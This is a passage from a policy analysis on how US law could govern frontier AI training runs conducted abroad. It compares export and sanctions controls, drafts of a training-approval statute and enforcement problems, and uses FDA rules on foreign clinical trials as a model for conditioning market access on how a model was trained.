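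In October 2026 the department proposed regulations under the Act that would ban investment in covered companies that develop any AI system. Whether an AI deal is illegal would then no longer depend on the compute thresholds, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal would also add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the existing rule remains in force in the meantime and that final regulations are due by March 13, 2027.

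### Iran sanctions and foreign subsidiaries

The Iran sanctions reach subsidiaries most directly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibitions on foreign entities owned or controlled by U.S. persons* bars a foreign company that Americans own or control from knowingly doing business with Iran that would be illegal for an American. An American owns or controls a company if they hold at least half of its equity or a majority of its board seats, or otherwise control its actions, policies or personnel decisions.

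If the subsidiary breaks the rule, the government can impose the civil penalty on the American parent, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. The government therefore does not need to collect a fine in Dubai.

Congress has rarely extended controls to American-owned foreign companies. *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*, a commentary on the Treasury Department's sanctions rules, identifies the Iran program as the only one under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that applies most of its prohibitions to such companies. The Cuba embargo has a similar reach but rests on an older statute.

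The table compares the four models. Fines in dollars are before adjustment for inflation.

| Model | Activity abroad | Americans covered | Foreign subsidiary | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 744.6 | Supporting weapons, military intelligence and some Chinese chip factories | Companies and individuals | Not covered itself; its American staff are | Civil: $300,000 or twice the transaction; criminal: $1 million and 20 years |
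| Part 810 | Nuclear assistance | Companies and individuals | Covered if under American direction or control | Civil fines; up to 10 years in prison, or life if meant to harm the United States |
| Outbound investment rule | Investing in Chinese technology companies | Companies and individuals | Parent must report deals and take reasonable steps to prevent banned ones | Civil: $250,000 or twice the transaction; criminal: $1 million and 20 years; forced sale |
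| Iran sanctions | Doing business with Iran | Companies and individuals | Prohibited directly | As for the outbound rule, with civil fines on the parent |

### Three drafts of a training rule

If Congress wants the approval rule to apply abroad, a first draft could prohibit any company organized under American law, including its foreign branches, from training a model of 5×10²⁶ FLOP or more anywhere without approval. This would stop the developer in the example, which rents the foreign cluster and trains the model itself.

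The developer could respond by creating an Emirati subsidiary, which this draft would not cover. The subsidiary would receive money and code from the parent and hire its own engineers. If the parent's engineers in California still ran the job, the government could argue that the parent was doing the training, but that argument would weaken as more of the work moved to Abu Dhabi. An anti-evasion clause like the one in the outbound rule would help more against a subsidiary created a month before the run than against one with years of real business.

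A second draft would add controlled subsidiaries, and its reach would depend heavily on the ownership test. If the developer formed a joint venture with G42 and each owned half, the Iran test would cover it, but the outbound rule's test of more than half would not. If the developer took only 40%, supplied the code and kept the right to use the weights, the Iran test could still cover the venture, provided the developer controlled its decisions.

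The second draft should also make the parent liable for an unapproved run, as the Iran rule does. A duty to take reasonable steps suits investments that a subsidiary might make without telling its parent. A subsidiary is unlikely to spend $700 million on a training run without the parent's knowledge, so Congress would have little reason to accept good internal procedures as a defense.

A third draft would also cover individuals. It could borrow from section 744.6 and prohibit Americans from knowingly performing any "contract, service, or employment" that helps with an unapproved run. The developer could still transfer the project to an independent Emirati company, but the developer's American engineers could not legally keep working on it.

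| Who trains the model | Companies only | Controlled subsidiaries added | Individuals added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American developer, on a rented cluster | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Its wholly owned Emirati subsidiary | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A venture owned half by the developer and half by G42 | Not covered | Depends on the ownership test | American staff covered in any case |
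| An independent Emirati company with American engineers | Not covered | Not covered | Engineers covered, company not |
| An independent Emirati company with no Americans | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A serious drawback of the third draft is that an American engineer at the French developer Mistral could need American approval to work on a run that is lawful in France. Congress could copy BIS's exemption for people who work for allied countries' companies, but an American developer could then have a British company do the training. A narrower duty would apply only when an American company had ordered the run or would receive the weights. This would leave most Americans at foreign companies free to do their jobs.

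These controls would still miss many foreign engineers who work abroad. The outbound rule treats anyone in the United States as a US person, so it would cover a Canadian researcher working in San Francisco. It would no longer cover that researcher after a move to Abu Dhabi, unless they were a US permanent resident. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so one could assemble a team without Americans, though it would have trouble doing so without its other employees noticing.

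### Finding and proving a violation

Rules on people's work abroad are hard to enforce because advice and code do not pass through customs. The U.S. outbound investment program depends largely on investors to report their own deals. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the department received about 100 notifications in roughly the program's first 21 months. The department also monitors investments that may be prohibited or unreported, but the number of notifications does not show how many deals it missed.

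A frontier run would be easier to find than most investments, partly because the developer's American accounts would probably show large payments to a foreign data center. Congress could also reward informants. People who report sanctions violations can receive 10% to 30% of the money the government collects in large cases. At the same rates, if the fine for an unapproved run were twice its $0.7 billion rental cost, an engineer who reported it could receive $140 million to $420 million.

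Violations may be harder to prove because logs and billing records could be abroad. An American court can order a company in the United States to produce foreign records, but foreign governments strongly object to such orders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 279 Subpoenas*. Federal prosecutors must therefore get written approval from the department's international office before issuing one. Getting approval could take up part of a 90-day training run.

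A well-drafted rule would reduce the need for foreign evidence by requiring the developer to keep copies of its compute contracts and training logs in the United States. The outbound rule similarly requires investors to keep the records supporting a notification for ten years and lets the Treasury Department demand reports under oath. The developer could falsify its records, but executives would then risk prison for lying as well as for the run. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the run passed the threshold without approval, not that the model was dangerous.

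### Conflict with the host's law

A foreign court may prevent a local subsidiary from following American orders. In 1965, the Treasury Department told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to a French court, arguing that breaking the contract would ruin the subsidiary. The court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary and complete the order. The Treasury Department then dropped its demand because Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary.

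An Emirati court could similarly appoint someone to take over a developer's subsidiary, and an owner such as G42 might welcome this. But a frontier model is much harder to finish without the parent company than trailers are. The administrator would need the parent's code, data and engineers, and the third draft would stop Americans from supplying any of them.

Direct conflicts with local law would also be rare, because the rule would forbid training and no host country is known to require anyone to train a frontier model. A data center operator could sue for unpaid rent, but the developer could pay it and leave the chips idle or use them for permitted work. Complying with orders to hand over records is more likely to violate local law, so Congress might include an exception for records that the host country forbids a company to disclose. The regulator could refuse to approve future runs at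 sites where such laws prevented inspection.

### Moving the parent or giving up citizenship

A developer could try to shed its American status by reincorporating in Abu Dhabi and making the American company a subsidiary of the new Emirati parent. This would achieve little if the engineers and executives stayed in California and the rules defined "United States person" to include anyone in the United States. In one BIS example, a foreign corporation opens an office in the United States, and that office counts as a United States person under the rules the example illustrates.

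Congress could also write a training statute that keeps treating a company as American for several years after it reincorporates abroad. American tax law already treats some of these companies as domestic if mostly the same shareholders own them afterwards. The rule would be harder to enforce against a company with no American staff, customers or assets left, but few frontier developers could give up all three without losing much of their business.

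An individual can renounce citizenship but must do so formally, normally in person at a consulate abroad. Wealthy people who renounce can owe tax as if they had sold most of their assets, which would be expensive for a founder whose wealth is in the developer's shares. Renouncing also does not erase liability for earlier acts. A foreign researcher on a work visa can leave much more easily, so a rule based on nationality would restrain founders and American executives more effectively than it would the research staff.

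### Constitutional objections

An American developer could not easily argue that Congress lacks power over its conduct abroad. In *Blackmer*, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the subpoena statute violated due process. According to the syllabus, the Court treated the power to call citizens home as inherent in sovereignty. The Constitution also gives Congress power over foreign commerce, which includes renting a foreign data center.

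A foreign subsidiary or a former citizen would have a better argument against prosecution, because some courts require a sufficient connection between the United States and a foreign defendant before American criminal law can apply. American ownership and American use of the finished weights would help show that connection. Penalizing the parent for the subsidiary's run would avoid much of the problem, because the defendant would then be an American company.

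The developer might also invoke free speech. Several federal courts have treated source code as protected expression, and a requirement to get permission before speaking is especially hard to defend. The government would answer that the rule regulates a very large computation, regardless of the ideas the developer wants to express. This answer is stronger for a rule about security and dangerous capabilities than for one that lets a regulator reject a model because of the views expressed in its output. But the developer could raise the same objection to a rule on training runs in the United States, so moving abroad would add little to its case.

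Engineers could object that they did not know what the law required of them. A technician who replaces a failed chip in Johor may not know how many operations the run will use or whether anyone approved it. Congress could limit liability to people who know that a run lacks approval and will pass the threshold, and exempt clerical and routine maintenance work. The regulator could also publish a list of approved runs so that engineers could check before taking part, although developers would object to revealing their plans to competitors. A confidential service that confirmed only whether a particular run was approved would avoid most of that problem.

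## How drug regulators treat clinical trials run abroad

A government that cannot easily control AI training abroad could forbid the sale of the finished product unless the company met certain standards in developing it, wherever the work took place. Drug regulators have long used this kind of *market-access condition*. Companies moved much of their testing on people out of the United States, often beyond the direct authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs Americans can buy. The FDA responded by setting conditions for accepting results from foreign trials.

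### Permission to test and permission to sell

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND), which describes the trial, the researchers' qualifications and the protections for participants. The company can start 30 days later unless the FDA orders it to wait. Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage in small groups, usually of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test whether the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 trials repeat this in larger groups. The company then applies to sell the drug and has to show that it is safe and effective.

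Before a drug trial, the FDA checks for unreasonable risks to participants, and the company can go ahead if the agency does not object. The company bears the full burden of proof only later, before it can sell the drug. Requiring AI developers to show that a model is safe before they train it would move that burden to the start.

Trials held entirely abroad do not need an IND. This is because an IND is an exemption from the legal ban on unapproved drugs in interstate commerce, according to *Challenges to FDA’s Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. A company can therefore avoid the American review by testing its drug in Peru, just as the developer in the example could avoid an approval rule that did not cover foreign training.

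American law can still apply to a foreign trial if the company exports the drug from the United States. One of the several ways to export an unapproved drug without an IND requires the company to certify that the trial will meet the FDA's conditions for foreign studies. This requirement resembles a chip license with conditions on training, and it has the same weakness, because a company can avoid it by making the drug abroad.

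### How much testing moved, and why

The Inspector General examined drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of the 121 applications with enough information, 97 (80%) included data from foreign trials, and 10 relied on foreign data alone. Companies enrolled 78% of the participants abroad, or about 69% if one Swedish trial with almost 83,000 participants is excluded. Western Europe accounted for 58% of the foreign participants, so much of the testing took place in countries with capable regulators.

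The FDA inspected very few of the sites.

| Location | Trial sites | Sites inspected | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,459 | 102 | 1.9% |
| Abroad | 6,485 | 45 | 0.7% |

Inspectors went to 20 of the 72 countries involved. They did not visit any site in Peru, where 13,628 people had taken part.

Companies mostly had ordinary business reasons to go abroad. Trials cost less in many countries and could enroll more people faster, and some governments expected local trials before approving a drug. Bollyky (2026), in testimony to Congress, adds that companies wanted patients who had not already received other treatments. The FDA already accepted foreign studies without an IND before 2008, though Bollyky argues that a rule change that year made them possible. That change, FDA's *Human Subject Protection; Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New*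 (2008), replaced one set of ethical conditions with another.

The growth before 2008 is also weak evidence that companies were escaping regulation. The foreign share of researchers running trials under INDs more than doubled between 1998 and 2008, but companies using INDs had accepted FDA oversight. Early trials are a better example of avoidance. Several FDA reviewers told the Inspector General that companies were increasingly running these trials abroad without INDs. The FDA could not measure the trend because it usually learned of such trials only when a company submitted the results years later.

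The number of clinical trials has grown fastest in China since then. China had fewer than 8% of the world's clinical trials in 2010 but registered more new trials than the United States by 2020, according to research cited in BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. Chinese companies presumably run many of these trials to test their own drugs, so the growth reflects new competitors as well as American companies moving their trials.

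The US government evidently thinks its own procedures help push trials abroad. In June 2026 the health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, which is meant to shorten early clinical development by as much as a year. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) describes the reforms as an attempt to attract early trials that companies would otherwise start overseas. An AI regulator could likewise reduce offshoring by deciding faster. If a developer could start training 30 days after filing unless the regulator objected, it would have little reason to pay a few hundred million dollars extra to train abroad.

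### The conditions for accepting foreign results

Section 312.120 of the FDA's regulations covers foreign studies run without an investigational new drug application. The study must be well designed and follow *good clinical practice*, a standard meant to make the data credible and protect participants. An independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts and keep reviewing it, and participants must normally give informed consent. The FDA must also be able to inspect the site to check the data if it considers this necessary.

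The company has to document how it met these conditions, including what the ethics committee decided, how researchers obtained consent and whether participants received any payment. It must provide patients' case records if the FDA asks, and keep its own records for two years after the agency's decision. The FDA can waive requirements in the interest of public health. It will not accept data from a study that fails the conditions as support for an application, but it will still examine the data, so evidence of harm can count against a drug.

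An application that relies only on foreign data has to meet a stricter test, which FindLaw's *§ 21.314.106 Foreign data* reproduces:

- the data apply to American patients and medical practice;
- the researchers have recognized competence;
- the FDA can accept the data as valid without an inspection, or can confirm them through an inspection or other appropriate means.

The FDA applies this policy flexibly, depending on the drug and the data. It can be hard to show that foreign data apply to American patients because, as AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials* explains, the American population is more diverse than many others and standards of care differ between countries.

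The EU has a similar rule for companies that cite earlier results when they apply to run a trial in Europe. Under Article 25(5) of Regulation 536/2014, an earlier trial run outside the EU must have followed principles equivalent to the regulation's on participants' rights and safety and on data reliability. A trial run under Japanese law, for example, can qualify if its protections are as good. The article also requires newer trials to have been registered in a public register before they started. Other EU legislation applies the ethical requirements to applications to sell a drug.

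### The sintilimab decision

In 2022, the FDA considered how far it could rely on foreign data when it reviewed sintilimab, a drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly. Sintilimab helps the immune system attack cancer. The main trial enrolled 397 lung cancer patients, all in China. All received chemotherapy, two-thirds with sintilimab and the rest with a placebo. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months without it.

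The FDA did not dispute that sintilimab had delayed the disease, but its main objection was that the trial's control group received chemotherapy alone. The agency had fully approved a similar drug, pembrolizumab, in combination with chemotherapy three days before the first patient joined the sintilimab trial in August 2018. Pembrolizumab had prolonged patients' lives, so American doctors no longer considered chemotherapy alone good enough. According to *FDA Opening Remarks* (Singh, 2022), the trial could not have taken place in the United States.

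The FDA had other complaints about the trial:

- It was not designed to test whether patients lived longer, which the FDA had come to expect for such drugs.
- The patients were younger than American lung cancer patients, and more of them were men.
- China approved the pembrolizumab combination in March 2019, but a new version of the consent form that August did not mention it.
- Inspectors had checked only a few sites.
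- The companies first discussed the trial with the FDA in April 2020, after they had the main results.

The FDA's outside cancer advisers voted 14–1 that the agency should require another trial showing that the results applied to American patients and medical care. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) record that the advisers found the evidence of safety and efficacy convincing but thought its relevance to Americans unproven. They noted that the trial was originally intended only for approval in China. The dissenting adviser agreed that trials in several regions were ideal but did not think the FDA should always insist on them.

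The companies replied that they had followed international guidelines meant to prevent duplicate trials, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA nixes approvals based only on foreign data*. The FDA refused approval about six weeks after the vote. It recommended a new trial, run in several regions, that would compare sintilimab with standard treatment and measure survival, according to Healio's *FDA rejects sintilimab with chemotherapy for nonsmall cell lung cancer* (2022). At least 25 other cancer drug programs relied solely or mainly on Chinese data, and the head of the FDA's cancer center warned that they could meet the same objections.

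Refusing sintilimab did American patients little harm because they already had several similar drugs. The FDA has been more flexible when patients lacked alternatives. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, another Chinese drug of the same type tested only in Asia, for a rare throat cancer that had no approved drug in the United States.

The decision came too late to help the 131 patients in the sintilimab trial's control group. All of them had started on a treatment that American doctors already considered outdated, though about 47% eventually switched to sintilimab. A regulator that controls only how trial results are used can discourage similar trials in the future, but it cannot protect patients in a trial that has finished.

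### Closed doors and the changes of 2025 and 2026

FDA staff have no legal right to demand entry to sites abroad, and China has delayed inspections by withholding visas, according to FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections*, which is mainly about drug factories. In November 2026, a House committee alleged that a researcher at a Chinese military hospital had obstructed FDA inspectors in 2021 and 2024 by requiring them to recognize Beijing's claims over Taiwan, according to IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026).

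The FDA can reject trial data when a hospital keeps its inspectors out, so a company that wants American approval has a strong reason to choose sites that will admit them. In a September 2026 editorial, four senior FDA officials made this threat more explicit by telling companies to treat a lack of inspection access as a material factor in their plans. The FDA has added inspectors in its China office and elsewhere and plans to publish more of their findings. It also plans more foreign inspections, including of Phase 1 trials, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026).

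The editorial followed reports of three deaths in separate gene therapy trials in China. Two members of Congress had asked the FDA to reject Chinese data unless the agency had recently audited the trial site. The officials did not go that far and wrote that many foreign institutions produce excellent data. The deaths alone do not show that weaker oversight was to blame, since experimental gene therapies have also killed patients in American trials.

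The FDA can act before a company applies to sell a treatment if part of the work is in the United States. In June 2025, the agency announced an immediate review of new trials that sent Americans' living cells to China and other "hostile countries" for genetic engineering and then returned them to the patients in the United States.

Companies have also changed their plans without a new law. According to the House committee, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly, Merck and Pfizer agreed not to start any more trials at Chinese military hospitals. The committee also wants to explore penalties on applications for therapies whose early trials took place in China, but its recommendations are not binding.

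### A market-access condition for AI

Congress could use the same approach with the American developer. It could ban anyone from selling a model in the United States, or using it in business there, if the model was trained with 5×10²⁶ FLOP or more and the training did not meet American standards. The developer could train in Johor without permission, but it would risk spending $0.7 billion on a model it could not use at home. The EU AI Act also ties its rules to market access, but it does not require approval before sale.

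Such a rule would regulate American companies' products in the American market, so Congress would not need to control G42 or track every chip. It would also cover foreign developers that wanted American customers. The condition would apply to the model, so a company could not avoid it by having an independent Emirati company do the training.

Clinical trials are an imperfect analogy for training because a trial produces evidence about a drug, while training produces the model itself. A badly run trial leaves the regulator without reliable evidence, but a regulator can test a finished model however the developer trained it. Drug manufacturing rules better explain why a regulator might keep a model off the market even if it passed every test. American law treats a drug as adulterated if the factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is visibly wrong with the batch.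 Testing a few pills can miss a defect, just as testing a model can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations.

The table shows what the regulator would need.

| Part of the drug system | Equivalent for a training run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Approval before selling or using a large model | Congress would have to create it |
| Public registration before a trial | Confidential filing of the training plan before the run | A developer might claim it had not yet decided to use the model in the United States |
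| Good clinical practice | A standard for security, testing and supervision during training | No regulator has settled on one |
| Patients' case records | Logs, test results and saved copies of the model | The developer creates them and could falsify them |
| Site inspections | Access to the data center, its records and staff | The host government could refuse |

The developer would have to know the standard before training, because it could not create some of the evidence later. A regulator can rerun a safety test on a half-trained model only if the developer saved a copy at that stage, and can find out who had access to the weights only if someone kept a log. Workload records from the chips or the cloud provider would be harder to falsify than the developer's own.

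A developer could obtain inspection rights in its contract with the data center. If the operator or the host government later kept inspectors out, the regulator could refuse the model, as the FDA can refuse data from a trial it cannot inspect. The contract should also require the operator to keep billing and access records, because the chips might be in use for other work by the time inspectors arrive.

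Inspecting AI training runs would be much more manageable than inspecting drug trials is for the FDA, which had nearly 12,000 trial sites to oversee for one year's approvals. A foreign trial inspection cost about $40,000 in 2008. Even at 25 times that cost, or $1 million per training run, inspecting the roughly 30 models that Epoch AI expects above 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2027 would cost $30 million, less than 5% of the rent for the example run.

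Congress could follow the EU's clinical trial rule and accept foreign training runs that meet equivalent standards. A British regulator's approval of a run might then count in the United States, which would spare developers a second review and give host countries a reason to adopt rules. Applying the same standard to domestic and foreign runs would also help the United States in trade disputes. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body accepted in principle that the United States could restrict imports of shrimp caught without protecting sea turtles, but ruled against the United States because it had treated exporting countries unequally. The case is an imperfect precedent because a model used over the internet is probably a service, and different trade rules apply to services.

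### Models that never reach the market

The FDA's power depends on the company's need to sell its drug. An AI developer, however, can profit from a model it only uses internally, so the rule above also covers business use. Internal use would be harder to detect, because it might be visible only to employees, whereas customers and competitors would notice an unapproved model on sale. If the developer kept the weights in Abu Dhabi and its staff in California used them remotely, the law would have to count that as use in the United States.

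The developer could also use the unapproved Johor model to generate training data, then use that data to train a smaller model in Oregon that met every standard and was approved. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover models trained substantially on another model's outputs, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would. But the regulator could not stop the developer from applying what its engineers had learned abroad, just as a drug company can use what it learned from a trial whose data the FDA rejected.

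Published weights are harder to control than unapproved drugs. Someone has to manufacture and ship each dose of a drug, but anyone with enough computing power can copy and run a downloaded model. The regulator could ban American cloud companies from offering an openly released model and penalize businesses that used it, but it would have little power over private users or foreign criminals. If a thief stole the weights, barring the developer from selling the model would punish the developer without affecting the thief's copy.

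A market-access condition also can't undo harm done during training. Participants bear most of the immediate risk in a clinical trial, whereas theft of a model's weights or a loss of control during training could harm people in many countries before anyone applied to sell the model. The possibility of being refused market access would encourage a developer to protect its model, but a developer that expected to earn enough from internal use might accept the risk of refusal.

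Finally, the regulator would have to be willing to refuse a valuable model. The FDA turned down sintilimab when patients had good alternatives, and an AI regulator would likewise find it easier to refuse a model if several developers had models of similar quality. If the Johor model were much better than its competitors at, say, medical research, hospitals and investors would press for a waiver. Each waiver would make the next developer more willing to train abroad first and ask for permission later.

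A country such as France could impose a market-access condition by itself, whereas a condition on chip licenses depends on American cooperation. The threat of losing market access would work best if France acted with the rest of the EU, because a developer could more easily give up French customers than the whole European market.
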